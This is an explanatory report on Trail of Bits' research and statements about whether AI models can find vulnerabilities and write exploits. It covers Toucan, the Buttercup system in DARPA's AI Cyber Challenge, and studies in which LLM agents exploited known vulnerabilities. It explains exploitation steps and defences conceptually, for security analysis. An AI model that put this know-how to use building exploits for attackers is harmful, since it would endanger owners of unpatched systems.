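# Trail of Bits on whether AI will automate exploit development

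## What separates finding a bug from writing an exploit

Exploit development means turning a flaw in software into an attack that achieves something for the attacker, such as running commands on another person's computer or copying data from it. It has long been specialist work, usually harder than finding the flaw. Language models have now made flaws easier to find. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) described a "firehose" of security findings from the newest models, which the maintainers of open-source software must sort into real vulnerabilities and plausible-sounding mistakes. Much of the danger depends on the separate question of whether the same models can also turn flaws into working attacks.

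Trail of Bits is a security research and consulting firm that has worked on both tasks since its founding in 2012. Companies hire it to audit products before release, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded some of its research. By its own count, it maintains more than 100 open-source projects. It has more than 140 engineers, according to AI Council's speaker biography *Dan Guido*. The firm was trying to automate security work well before language models could help. In 2015 it qualified for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between programs that hunt for vulnerabilities automatically, and its *Conference talks & presentations* lists a 2016 talk by Sophia D'Antoine on generating exploits automatically. Buttercup, its entry in the later AI Cyber Challenge, came second in 2025. According to Trail of Bits (2025), that contest rewarded finding vulnerabilities,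 proving that they existed and patching them.

Trail of Bits has issued no single official view on AI and exploits, but several of its people have given their own. Dan Guido is its co-founder and chief executive. Michael Brown, a principal security engineer, explained Buttercup's mix of language models and older tools on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast about open-source security. Heidy Khlaaf directed the firm's machine-learning assurance engineering when she and Brown wrote its submission to the White House. Both have since left the firm. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf also led cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Riccardo Schirone, a senior security engineer, gave a talk with Guido in 2025 on what frontier AI means for cybersecurity. Fredrik Dahlgren is a principal security engineer.

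### From a suspected flaw to a working attack

A bug is any flaw in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to break the program's security. Getting from a suspected bug to a dependable attack takes several steps, which are easier to follow with an invented example.

A website that makes thumbnails from photographs might, for example, copy each photograph's caption into a space in memory with room for 64 characters. A reviewer who sees no check on the caption's length near the copy will suspect a bug. But code elsewhere in the program may already reject long captions, in which case no photograph can overflow the space. Deciding which bug reports are real, reachable and serious is called triage, and it takes up much of a maintainer's time.

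If no such check exists, the bug is reachable, but someone still has to build a file that triggers it. The file must look enough like a photograph to pass the program's other tests, which can take a long time even for someone who knows exactly where the flaw is. Once the file works, the program writes past the end of its 64 characters and probably crashes. The file is now a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrably triggers the flaw, but an attacker can only use it to break the thumbnail maker.

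An exploit has to control what the program does next. Luck matters because the result depends on what data sits in memory just after the caption. An attacker may be able to control the program if that data helps determine which instructions run next, but the flaw may remain a nuisance if the program never uses the data again.

Operating systems and browsers contain defences against this kind of steering. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running instructions from memory that should hold only data. Address randomisation moves the program's contents around in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. A sandbox confines the program. Dumitraș (2014), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, describes it as an added layer that contains malicious code and keeps it from gaining higher privileges on the user's system. An attacker who controls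 a sandboxed program often needs a second vulnerability to get out.

Then the attack has to work on machines the attacker has never seen. Real targets run different versions of the software, on different operating systems and with different security products. A failed attempt can crash the target and alert its owner, so a reliable exploit has to work on most attempts.

Showing that one step of an attack works is weak evidence that the whole attack will, because the chances of failure at each step compound. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack needs three steps to work, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds about 73% of the time. If each step works only 60% of the time, the attack succeeds about 22% of the time. For the whole attack to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

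Some flaws take far fewer steps to exploit. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a website that passes them on without checking them, and has no memory defences to bypass. In Rapid7's *Dangerous Things #1*, an interview from early 2012, Guido called these attacks "low overhead" and said this appealed to politically motivated hackers, who cared little about exactly what they broke into. Cross and Valasek (2011) reported in *The State of Security Vulnerabilities in 2011* that web applications accounted for 49% of disclosed vulnerabilities in 2010 and 41% in 2011. The long sequence of steps best describes exploiting memory errors in browsers, phones and operating systems, so a claim that AI "can write exploits" means little unless it specifies the kind of flaw and the target.

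### What a machine can check

Tools were finding bugs automatically for decades before language models did. Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. It can cover code that rarely runs, but it produces only suspected flaws, some of which involve situations that never arise. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, traces the method to a night in 1988 when a storm put noise on the phone line that one of the book's authors was using to connect to a university computer. The garbled characters crashed ordinary programs, which suggested that random input might be a good way to test them.

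Trail of Bits' *Master fuzzing with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2024) teaches fuzzing with a tiny function that fails only when its input begins with "abc". A random input has one chance in 256 × 256 × 256, or about one in 16.8 million, of beginning that way. Many fuzzers need far fewer tries because they record which parts of the code each input reached and build on the inputs that got further. In the ideal case, a fuzzer that keeps each correct letter it finds needs an average of 256 tries per letter, or 768 in total.

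The fuzzer also needs a harness, the small program that feeds its inputs into the part of the software under test. Trail of Bits' *harness-writing*, a guide that programmers can load into an AI coding assistant, warns that a bad harness can miss entire subsystems or produce crashes that nobody can reproduce. It also recommends aiming for hundreds or thousands of runs a second.

Such speeds are useful because a crash is easy to recognise. The program stops, or a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer reports that the program has accessed memory it shouldn't have. No person has to judge the outcome, so an automated system can keep guessing and testing all night. Some crashes are hard to reproduce, though. Trail of Bits' testing handbook addresses a common complaint that a crash appears in the fuzzer but vanishes when the user runs the program on the same input outside it. The program may behave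 differently from one run to the next, or may depend on state outside the input.

Severity is harder to judge because it concerns what an attacker could do beyond the crash. Cross and Valasek discussed a flaw that first became public as a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could only crash the program. Microsoft said it would be nearly impossible to exploit. Such a claim is partly a prediction of what other people will figure out, so running the program again cannot settle it.

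Reliability falls somewhere between the two. A tester can put a secret file on a practice machine and have a script check whether the exploit retrieves it, which gives an automated system a clear yes or no. But that result covers only that machine's software and defences. Testing against the variety of real targets requires knowing what software and defences they use and building many practice machines to match.

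### Zero-days and known vulnerabilities

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. A known vulnerability, one already disclosed publicly, stays useful to attackers until every affected system is patched, which can take a long time. In *Mobile Exploit Intelligence Project*, Arpaia and Guido (2012) cited figures from the security company Lookout on two Android flaws. It took 294 days for half the affected devices to have a patch for one flaw, and more than 240 days for the other.

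An attacker who wants a zero-day must first find a flaw. With a known vulnerability, the public description and the patch often show where the flaw is, and sometimes a proof of vulnerability is public too. The attacker still has to gain control, get past the defences and make the attack reliable. An AI system that never found a new bug could still do harm if it did this later work quickly, before system owners had installed the patch.

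### Guido on what attackers do with exploits

By 2011, Guido was arguing that the number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to danger. That April, before Trail of Bits opened, he told the SOURCE Boston conference that the most popular exploit kits, the packages criminals used for mass attacks, drew on only 27 of the flaws discovered in the previous two years (Dark Reading, *Expert*, 2011). The security company Secunia had counted more than 8,000 vulnerabilities in 2010 alone. Kit makers were copying exploits from public disclosures and from attacks on particular companies rather than writing their own.

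The kits' borrowed exploits were fragile. The kits could attack 19 memory-corruption vulnerabilities, and Guido (2011) counted 14 of those attacks that turning on DEP would have blocked. He concluded in *A Case Study of Intelligence-Driven Defense*, an article written while he was at the security firm iSEC Partners, that basic, generic defences worked against mass malware.

The figure of 14 out of 19 reflects the kit authors' skill as much as the strength of the defence, since a more skilled writer might have found a way around DEP. Guido (2013) allowed for this in *The Exploit Intelligence Project*, where he looked for defences that malware writers lacked the ability to bypass and expected a few simple ones to suffice until the kits became substantially more sophisticated. He also distinguished whether a vulnerability could be exploited from how likely anyone was to exploit it. The finding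 applied to opportunistic mass attacks, not to attacks by a well-funded group on a chosen target.

In the Rapid7 interview, his thesis was "Attackers are resource-constrained too." He added that "Writing exploits is incredibly hard" and complained that many people treat knowledge of a vulnerability as equivalent to an exploit. He compared the value of the two again in a podcast with Threatpost that April.

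Arpaia and Guido expressed the idea as an inequality in November 2012. An attack makes sense for a criminal only if it costs less than the potential revenue. On a phone, that cost includes getting malicious code onto the device and then escaping the limits the phone places on apps. Attacks through the phone's browser looked unattractive because they offered 10 to 20 times fewer potential targets than desktop computers did and required more than one exploit. Arpaia and Guido found none in their data on Android and iPhone attacks from 2011 and 2012.

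Arpaia and Guido listed nine exploits that worked across Android devices rather than on a single model, and malware had used three of them. Two of the other six needed separate configuration for each device, a reliability problem that may explain why criminals didn't use them. All the exploits that malware used came from public "jailbreaks", which enthusiasts write to unlock phones. Arpaia and Guido concluded that malware authors had "no ability to write exploits", yet the same slides call new Android exploits "too easy" to write. These remarks are consistent if the first describes criminals and the second describes the jailbreak community. Android had plenty of usable flaws, but the criminals lacked the skill to exploit them.

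Guido's forecasts in the Rapid7 interview followed from that shortage. He expected well-resourced groups to learn to break out of sandboxes, and mass-malware groups to remain unable to customise exploits and rely increasingly on tricking people. Criminals could also try to buy the skill. As anecdotal evidence that exploits were becoming scarce, Dumitraș mentions that in 2013 the creator of the Blackhole exploit kit advertised a $100,000 budget for zero-day exploits. A machine that wrote reliable exploits cheaply would end the shortage behind Guido's forecasts, even if the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same.

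## 2023: models judged weak at new bugs and at expert exploitation

In 2023, Trail of Bits' staff thought existing language models were poor at discovering new vulnerabilities and at the hardest kinds of exploitation, but still expected attackers to find uses for the models.

### The Toucan trial

Part of that view came from the firm's own auditing work. Over four months, a team of auditors, developers and machine-learning specialists built Toucan, a tool to look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Toucan used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code. Trail of Bits audits contracts written in the language Solidity and already had a static analysis tool for them, Slither.

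Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits*, posted on 22 March 2023, describes chains of questions that built on one another. The chain on ownership, meaning which account has special control over a contract, began with an explanation of the concept and examples for Codex. The questions that followed were whether any function could change the owner, who could call it, and whether someone other than the current owner could. If Codex answered yes to the last question, Toucan recorded a finding.

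After much work on the ownership prompt, Toucan passed six of seven tests on programs of fewer than 50 lines. The same prompt then produced 15 findings on eight programs of more than 300 lines, and four were false. Results worsened more on larger programs for integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around. Toucan was right on 10 of 11 small examples, with one false positive, but six of its 12 findings on five larger contracts were false. In four of those six, Codex had made something up or failed to follow directions.

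Eleven of Toucan's 15 findings were correct, but the post doesn't count the problems it missed in the larger programs, so the figures don't show how much of an audit it could have done. A correct ownership finding also meant only that the owner could change at that point in the code, which the programmer may have intended.

The team was more troubled by how fragile the results were. Slight changes to the original small tests usually made the ownership prompt fail. Codex would ignore a comparison such as "less than" and judge by the names of functions and variables instead. It could describe re-entrancy, in which an outside contract calls back into the first one before the first has finished updating its records, but did not seem to recognise it in code. Codex also tended to answer yes, and failed to filter out false positives from a prototype Slither detector. The team warned that it was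 "very easy to delude yourself" with a prompt that worked on a few examples.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a few days before the post came out, so the team quickly repeated some of the experiments by hand in ChatGPT. GPT-4 was considerably better at Solidity than GPT-3.5 but still could not reason about how functions affect one another. It was worse than Codex at some things, including understanding integer overflow. Codex and GPT-4 both failed a blockchain assessment that the firm sometimes uses in hiring, though GPT-4 did better.

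Only the hiring test directly supports the comparison with humans in the post's title. Trail of Bits said the trial did not meet the standards of scientific research, because its purpose was to decide whether to develop Toucan further. The team also admitted it might have been one or two prompts away from success, and thought the next generation of models might make capable assistants. Toucan is reasonable evidence that Codex wasn't ready to help with the firm's Solidity audits in early 2023, but it tested only bug finding, so it is no evidence about exploit writing.

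### Guido on breadth and mastery

On 18 July 2023, Guido addressed the Technology Advisory Committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets. In his written summary, *How AI will affect cybersecurity*, he said AI was better at problems that need broad knowledge and where mistakes are acceptable, such as documenting a function or writing a phishing email. He said it was "not great" at problems that need mastery and correctness, such as finding and exploiting a zero-day in iOS.

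That example combines two difficult jobs on a well-defended target. A model could fail at it and still attack a neglected website through SQL injection, or exploit an iPhone flaw that someone else had found. Guido's slides in the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) made the broader claim that AI "won't write an exploit for you" but can make exploit writing more productive. They listed successes at the firm, including identifying and triggering bugs, reasoning about how a program lays out its memory, and writing scripts to launch exploits. Writing a launch script is the last and easiest part of the job, since the script runs an attack that somebody has already worked out.

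The slides called these "empirical results" but gave no counts. Guido quoted OpenAI to support the claim that the models were weak at exploitation. OpenAI had hired outside security experts to test GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough, but "performed poorly at building exploits" for the ones identified. That is decent support for Guido's claim about the best model then available.

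Exploitation less clearly belongs among the tasks where mistakes are unacceptable. A finished exploit has to be correct, but the attempts along the way don't, provided that the attacker can quickly test each one. One of the questions in Guido's slides for judging whether AI changes an industry's risk was whether mistakes are "acceptable, or easy to catch". By that test, the outlook for automated exploitation depended partly on how easily a system could try again, as well as on the model's skill.

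Guido also said the firm's experience suggested that a mid-level practitioner could work at an expert's level with AI's help, which seems at odds with his view that AI lacked mastery. The CFTC's *Minutes of the July 18, 2023 Meeting* (2023) record a narrower claim that is compatible with that view, namely that AI can accelerate mid-level engineers, particularly on tasks that need breadth and tolerate mistakes. He offered no measurements for either claim. He told the committee that the field had no effective, systematic way to evaluate models' cyber capabilities, and called for benchmarks comparing AI with existing tools and with people of varying expertise.

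He expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term. He thought the first defences to suffer would be phishing training, antivirus and other tools that recognise known attack patterns, efforts to identify who was behind an attack, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounty programmes were vulnerable because ChatGPT could write plausible reports that only a highly paid expert could show to be wrong. None of these predictions required a model to write a new exploit. According to the slides, defence might benefit more from AI in the end, "with investment".

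### Brown and Khlaaf on unfamiliar code

Brown and Khlaaf made a stronger claim about bug finding in their *Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, written for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The document has no date, but OSTP (2023) had asked for comments by 7 July, and Trail of Bits (2023) posted a summary on 18 July, the day of Guido's talk.

According to Brown and Khlaaf, language models did no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse, at finding vulnerabilities in programs that were not publicly available and discussed online. They concluded that the models' apparent skill probably came from memorisation, since the training data included many articles about vulnerable code.

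They cited no test for this claim. They did cite Toucan for the general point that generative models are poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities, but Toucan could not have shown that the models were guessing on unseen code. To protect its clients' code, the team had run Toucan only on open-source GitHub projects, which Codex would already have indexed. The closest thing to relevant evidence is that small changes to the tests broke the results. Memorisation could explain that, but so could a prompt fitted too closely to a few examples.

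In April 2023, Cheshkov, Zadorozhny and Levichev, in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Model for Vulnerability Detection*, tested OpenAI's models on 308 Java functions from public GitHub projects, a mix of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. GPT-3.5 flagged 80% of the vulnerable functions and nearly as many of the patched ones. It scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. This result supports Brown and Khlaaf's low opinion of the models but not their explanation, because memorisation should have helped with public code. The test was also harsh because it showed the model one function at a time, and a flaw can depend on code elsewhere.

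*Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?* (David, Zhou and colleagues, June 2023) came closer to testing the claim. It tested GPT-4 on five newly written contracts, each with 15 planted flaws, by asking about 38 types of vulnerability one at a time. GPT-4 caught 59 of the 75 flaws (79%) and raised false alarms in 37 of the 115 checks where the flaw was absent (32%). It therefore did much better than guessing on code it could not have memorised.

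The result changed when each contract had only two flaws. GPT-4 caught two of the 10 and raised 38 false alarms out of a possible 180, so it reported a flaw about a fifth of the time whether or not the flaw was there. It caught six of the 10 when given an open-ended request to review the code, but David and colleagues did not count the false alarms in that test. Real contracts are more likely to have a few flaws than 15, so Brown and Khlaaf's claim was too sweeping but nearly right for the work an auditor would want done. In 2024, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* still found GPT-4 no better than random guessing at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

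Brown and Khlaaf were more hopeful about other kinds of AI. They cited DARPA-funded research in which scanners that represent a program as a graph of connected parts outperformed conventional scanners on some classes of vulnerability. They advised defenders to use AI-based and traditional tools together, and suggested watermarking language models' output so that investigators could trace exploits to particular models. Guido, by contrast, expected AI to make attackers harder to identify and thought capable open-source models had already made attempts to restrict access futile.

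### Known vulnerabilities looked easier

Brown and Khlaaf's "deeper concern" was that advanced or specialised models had the potential to let attackers rapidly develop or customise exploits for known vulnerabilities. Attackers with little skill could then strike before system owners had installed the patches, including in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits was less cautious in the summary it posted, writing that attackers "can use" such AI in this way.

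The document suggests that AI is closer to exploiting known flaws than to discovering new ones, even though exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it. This is possible because a known flaw's public description and patch give the attacker a head start, and customising an existing exploit is easier still. The prediction also fits the idea that models rely on what people have already written. But the known flaws most useful to an attacker are recent and may be missing from a model's training data, in which case the attacker would have to give the model the description or let it search the web.

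The response cited no experiment in which a model had done this, and OpenAI's testers had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits even for flaws that were already identified. Given the evidence available in mid-2023, the full response's word "potential" was defensible, but the summary's "can use" was premature.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested this directly in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). They gave GPT-4 a terminal, a web browser and web search, and had it attack 15 known vulnerabilities in test copies of real software. With the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 at least once in five tries, although only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Each success cost about $8.80. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one.

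The gap seems to confirm that known flaws were the more immediate danger. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still correctly identified five of the 15 vulnerabilities, but it exploited only one of those, so exploitation was still a serious obstacle for flaws it had to find itself.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) doubted that the agent had developed exploits. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, he found simple public exploits for 11 of the flaws, which the agent could have looked up. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, with no web search, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. He could not check what the agent had done because Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompts. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply public attack information, but much weaker evidence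 that it could write an exploit from a description alone. That doubt does not apply to newer models. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from Firefox and Windows patches without internet access.

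## 2024 to March 2026: Buttercup and AI-assisted audits

Toucan had relied on a language model to judge whether code was flawed. In its next large AI project, Buttercup, Trail of Bits left most of that judgement to conventional tools and used models to assist them. Buttercup was the company's entry in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

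### What the AI Cyber Challenge scored

The contest ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams got through a semifinal in August 2024, and their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours in the final, which opened in June 2025. Each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model queries, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on the competition's database and the finalists' code. Several of its authors had worked on the winning entry.

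The organisers planted vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java projects, such as the file-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark. A system earned up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, up to six for a patch, and up to one for judging whether a static-analysis alert was real, but none for an exploit. It could also gain or lose up to seven points depending on how correctly it grouped its findings about the same flaw. Late answers earned less, and frequent mistakes reduced the total. The points reflected how much work each answer would save a maintainer.

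DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". To prove one, a system submitted the input bytes and named the harness and, where relevant, the sanitizer (a runtime checker such as AddressSanitizer). DARPA then ran the input and rejected it if it didn't reliably reproduce the crash.

Such a proof falls far short of an exploit. In the thumbnail example, a photograph with a 65-character caption would count as proof, because AddressSanitizer stops the program as soon as it writes past the 64-character space. Ordinary users run the program without AddressSanitizer, so the extra character might have no noticeable effect, and an attacker would still have to carry out all the later steps of an attack. Because the harness bypasses the rest of the program, the proof also doesn't show that an attacker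 could get the same bytes to the vulnerable code in a finished product.

Some of the planted flaws let an attacker do little more than cause disruption. Six in the PDF library PDFBox only made the program hang or run out of memory. The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it is narrower for command injection, which the contest also included. Memory defences don't stop command injection or SQL injection.

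In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems "detected, exploited, and patched" flaws, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its entry in the AI Cyber Challenge. The targets in the earlier contest were simplified programs on a purpose-built operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software but didn't include exploitation, so Buttercup had no reason to attempt an exploit, and its score can't show whether it could have written one.

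### How Buttercup worked

Buttercup built a project's source code with and without sanitizers, then ran two existing fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Fuzzers waste much of their time on inputs that a program rejects at once, so Buttercup had language models write short Python programs that generated better starting inputs for the fuzzers to build on. For the thumbnail maker, such a program might assemble valid photographs and vary only the caption. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) credited the models with an implicit understanding of complex inputs, such as SQL injection attacks, that random changes rarely produce.

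Models also tried to write inputs that would trigger bugs directly, and Buttercup passed their attempts to the fuzzer as further starting points. Two static analysis tools, tree-sitter and CodeQuery, indexed the source code so that the models could query it for context instead of reading a whole project.

Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* explained that Buttercup recorded a proof of vulnerability when an input triggered a sanitizer, crashed the program or made it time out. Buttercup removed duplicates and sent the rest to its patching agents, which are models with assigned roles and access to tools. Trail of Bits counted seven agents, while Zhang and colleagues described four main roles: diagnosing the cause, choosing how to fix it, writing the patch, and studying failures to advise on the next attempt.

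Buttercup then rebuilt the program, checked that the inputs no longer triggered the flaw, and ran the project's tests. If anything failed, the agents tried again. Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws it had proved.

### The August 2025 final

Buttercup came second and won $3 million. Trail of Bits reported that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 across 48 challenges in 23 repositories. The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

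Fuzzing without AI could have produced some of these results. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the challenges under laboratory conditions, they found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The fuzzers caught 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Even so, six of the finalists, including Buttercup, each found between seven and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Many of those flaws lay behind obstacles such as compressed data or unusual text encodings, which a model can work out from the code. Buttercup relied mostly on basic fuzzing and models to find bugs, so the models probably explain most of its advantage.

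The result also weakens the firm's 2023 claim that models were only guessing on unfamiliar code. In *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), Trail of Bits had worried that DARPA would reuse publicly documented flaws, which models might have memorised. The organisers instead wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration, so recalling a published article would not have been enough. But Brown acknowledged in OpenSSF's *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026) that the models had seen the open-source projects containing the flaws in training, which he thought made patching easier.

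Buttercup might have scored higher had it kept running. It stopped making progress after the third of the final's seven phases, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Third-placed Theori also stalled, but it would have finished ahead of Buttercup without a 16-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that 89% of Buttercup's submissions were correct, compared with 44% of Theori's.

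Trail of Bits published what each team had spent in the final:

| Team | Points | Model queries | Computing | Total | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | $151 |

The firm called Buttercup's cost of $181 a point "remarkable efficiency". That was well below Team Atlanta's cost, but Theori scored nearly the same as Buttercup and paid about 17% less per point. Team Atlanta also scored almost 80% more than Buttercup, and extra points may cost more once a system has found the easiest flaws. The table excludes development costs, for which each finalist had received $2 million after the semifinal.

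Only about a quarter of Buttercup's points came from proofs of vulnerability, and nearly all the rest from patches and correct grouping, so a point is not equivalent to a flaw. Dividing the total cost by 28 vulnerabilities gives about $1,400 each, including the patching. Neither figure shows what an exploit would cost.

Trail of Bits also described Buttercup as "production-ready" and released a version that runs on a laptop. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) judged all seven published systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. That criticism fits the competition version of Buttercup, which the firm has stopped maintaining, better than the laptop version, which runs without the contest's infrastructure. But the firm demonstrated the laptop version in its release post only on a sample project with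 a planted flaw, which is weak evidence that it is "production-ready".

Guido and Schirone's November 2025 talk, "AIxCC Floating All Boats", was also about making the system widely usable, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*. They gave it at Berkeley RDI's *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* workshop, which covered AI in both attack and defence.

### Brown's case for combining models with older tools

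Brown, Buttercup's lead designer, wanted to use whichever technique suited each part of the job. In Unsupervised Learning's *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* (2025), he distinguished problems for which a programmer can prescribe the steps from problems that are easier to describe through examples. He put the search for a crashing input in the first group, since a fuzzer can keep trying inputs. He thought patching suited models because conventional tools can't fix unusual bugs, while models have learned from large numbers of past fixes.

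Brown did not trust models to decide whether a flaw existed. One of his colleagues took code with a formal proof of correctness and asked a model several hundred times where the vulnerability was. The model invented one every time. It did somewhat better when asked whether the code had a vulnerability at all. The experiment was unpublished, and asking "where" encourages a false answer. Still, it explains why Buttercup's patching agents started work only after a crash had shown there was something to fix.

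Brown also argued that errors compound when models are chained, just as they do across the steps of an attack. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 15-step job correctly about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). If ordinary code can do 12 of those steps without error, the success rate rises to 97%. Brown warned that a long enough chain could produce wrong answers almost 80% of the time. A 15-step chain would fail about that often if the model's accuracy on each step were 90% instead of 99%.

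The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them along the way. If the system can recognise a failure and make up to three independent attempts, a step that works 60% of the time will succeed about 94% of the time. Buttercup's patching agents benefited from this kind of checking, and an attacker with a practice machine could too. Brown was not talking about exploits, and his arithmetic gives no reason to think that a model with good ways to check its work could not develop them.

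The final gave mixed support to his view that models are poor at finding crashing inputs, which he repeated on the OpenSSF podcast in February 2026. Trail of Bits estimated that the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its proofs through direct AI reasoning. That team earned 52.3 points for proofs of vulnerability, against Buttercup's 52.4. Buttercup's stall may make the other team look better by comparison, but its models were clearly finding crashing inputs. The result that supports his view came from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing to find bugs and earned 70.1 points.

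Buttercup did not use reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Brown thought that at best they would rediscover the steps his engineers had already programmed, and at a higher price. Leaving them out was sensible for a contest whose steps were known in advance, but it makes Buttercup's performance poor evidence of what the strongest models of 2025 could do with more freedom. Brown said that models had exceeded his expectations at patching and at writing inputs for the fuzzer.

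### Two hundred bugs a week

By March 2026, Trail of Bits was giving models much more freedom in its paid audits. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, Guido described a year spent rebuilding the firm around AI, starting with the support of about 5% of the staff. The firm adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as its standard tool. Its engineers wrote down their methods as "skills", reusable instructions that an agent can follow, and by then had 201 of them, along with 84 specialised agents. More than 20 plugins covered specific vulnerability classes, such as integer arithmetic errors in Go programs. Agents could also run Slither, the firm's existing smart-contract tool.

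Guido wrote that for "certain clients where the codebase and scope allow it", the firm went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. An auditor would set many agents to search different parts of the code at once. The auditor would then validate the results. Buttercup had also relied on a check outside the model, but it used crashes rather than a person's review.

The figure includes bugs of every severity. Guido did not say how many projects reached 200, whether he was counting before or after validation, or whether the 15 and the 200 came from comparable code. He also gave no count of false alarms, which had been one of Toucan's main problems. The claim is believable for the firm's best weeks, but it does not measure how much AI improves a typical audit.

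Guido also said that AI was first to discover about 20% of the bugs the firm reports to clients. This suggests that 200-bug weeks were rare. Suppose people find 15 bugs in an ordinary week, and agents find another 185 in an exceptional one. If every bug is reported, exceptional weeks would need to make up only about 2% of project time for AI's share to reach 20%. They could be more common if auditors leave many of the agents' minor findings out of the reports, or if the 20% includes months before the agents were working well.

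None of these numbers measures exploitation. An auditor has the client's cooperation and usually the source code, and can report a bug without building an attack. An auditor who validated 200 bugs in a 40-hour week would spend 12 minutes on each, which is rarely enough to develop a reliable exploit for a memory error by hand. Guido (2026), in the abstract of the conference talk *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, described judging which bugs matter as the bottleneck. Attackers who used the same methods would have more flaws to choose from, but would not gain the exploit-writing skill that Guido had earlier found criminals lacked.

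## April 2026 onward: cheap bug finding and the first exploits

By spring 2026, Guido regarded AI bug finding as old news and was more concerned about exploits. He explained why on *The Archive*, a podcast about cryptocurrency and start-ups. The April 2025 date on CEOInterviews' transcript page, *Dan Guido on cybersecurity*, must be wrong, because Guido talked about Anthropic's Claude Mythos in the interview and said the AI Cyber Challenge took place "last summer". Security podcasts were discussing Mythos by 13 April 2026, the date of Risky Business' *Mythos and 0day* (2026).

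"We could find bugs with AI years ago," Guido said, according to CEOInterviews' *Dan Guido on AI*. He thought that by the summer of 2025, 15 or 20 AI systems could already find an effectively unlimited number of bugs. He cited Buttercup and said the firm had won the contest, although it came second. The contest supports his point that AI bug finding predated Mythos. But Anthropic had claimed that Mythos could both find and exploit zero-days in real open-source software, and Buttercup never attempted an exploit.

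Guido said only a few companies had needed to worry about zero-days. Attackers got into most others through reused passwords, misconfigured systems and trickery. He expected "many more companies" to face zero-day attacks over the next 12 months, as flaws multiplied and people became able to write exploits for them. His 2012 forecasts were based on a shortage of exploit writers, which he now expected to ease.

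He still thought AI would help defenders more than attackers in the medium term. According to CEOInterviews' transcript, he reasoned that AI is good at matching patterns, so a company that gave an AI system all its data could spot activity that didn't fit. That would help catch intruders but wouldn't make exploits harder to write, so both predictions could come true.

### Cheap discovery, scarce judgement

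In his AI Council talk, posted online in June, Guido said a leading AI lab was sending Trail of Bits hundreds of bugs a week. The lab's staff had reviewed them and sent only those its system rated high or critical. Fewer than half passed Trail of Bits' triage. About 10% could not be reproduced, 10% were false positives, 20% already had a patch, and 15% dropped from critical to medium severity.

Those figures are better than they sound, because bugs that were already patched or of medium severity were still real. Only about 20% of the reports failed because the flaw was absent or nobody could reproduce it. At least after the lab's review, the models' reports mostly identified real flaws, but their assessments of whether those flaws mattered were less reliable.

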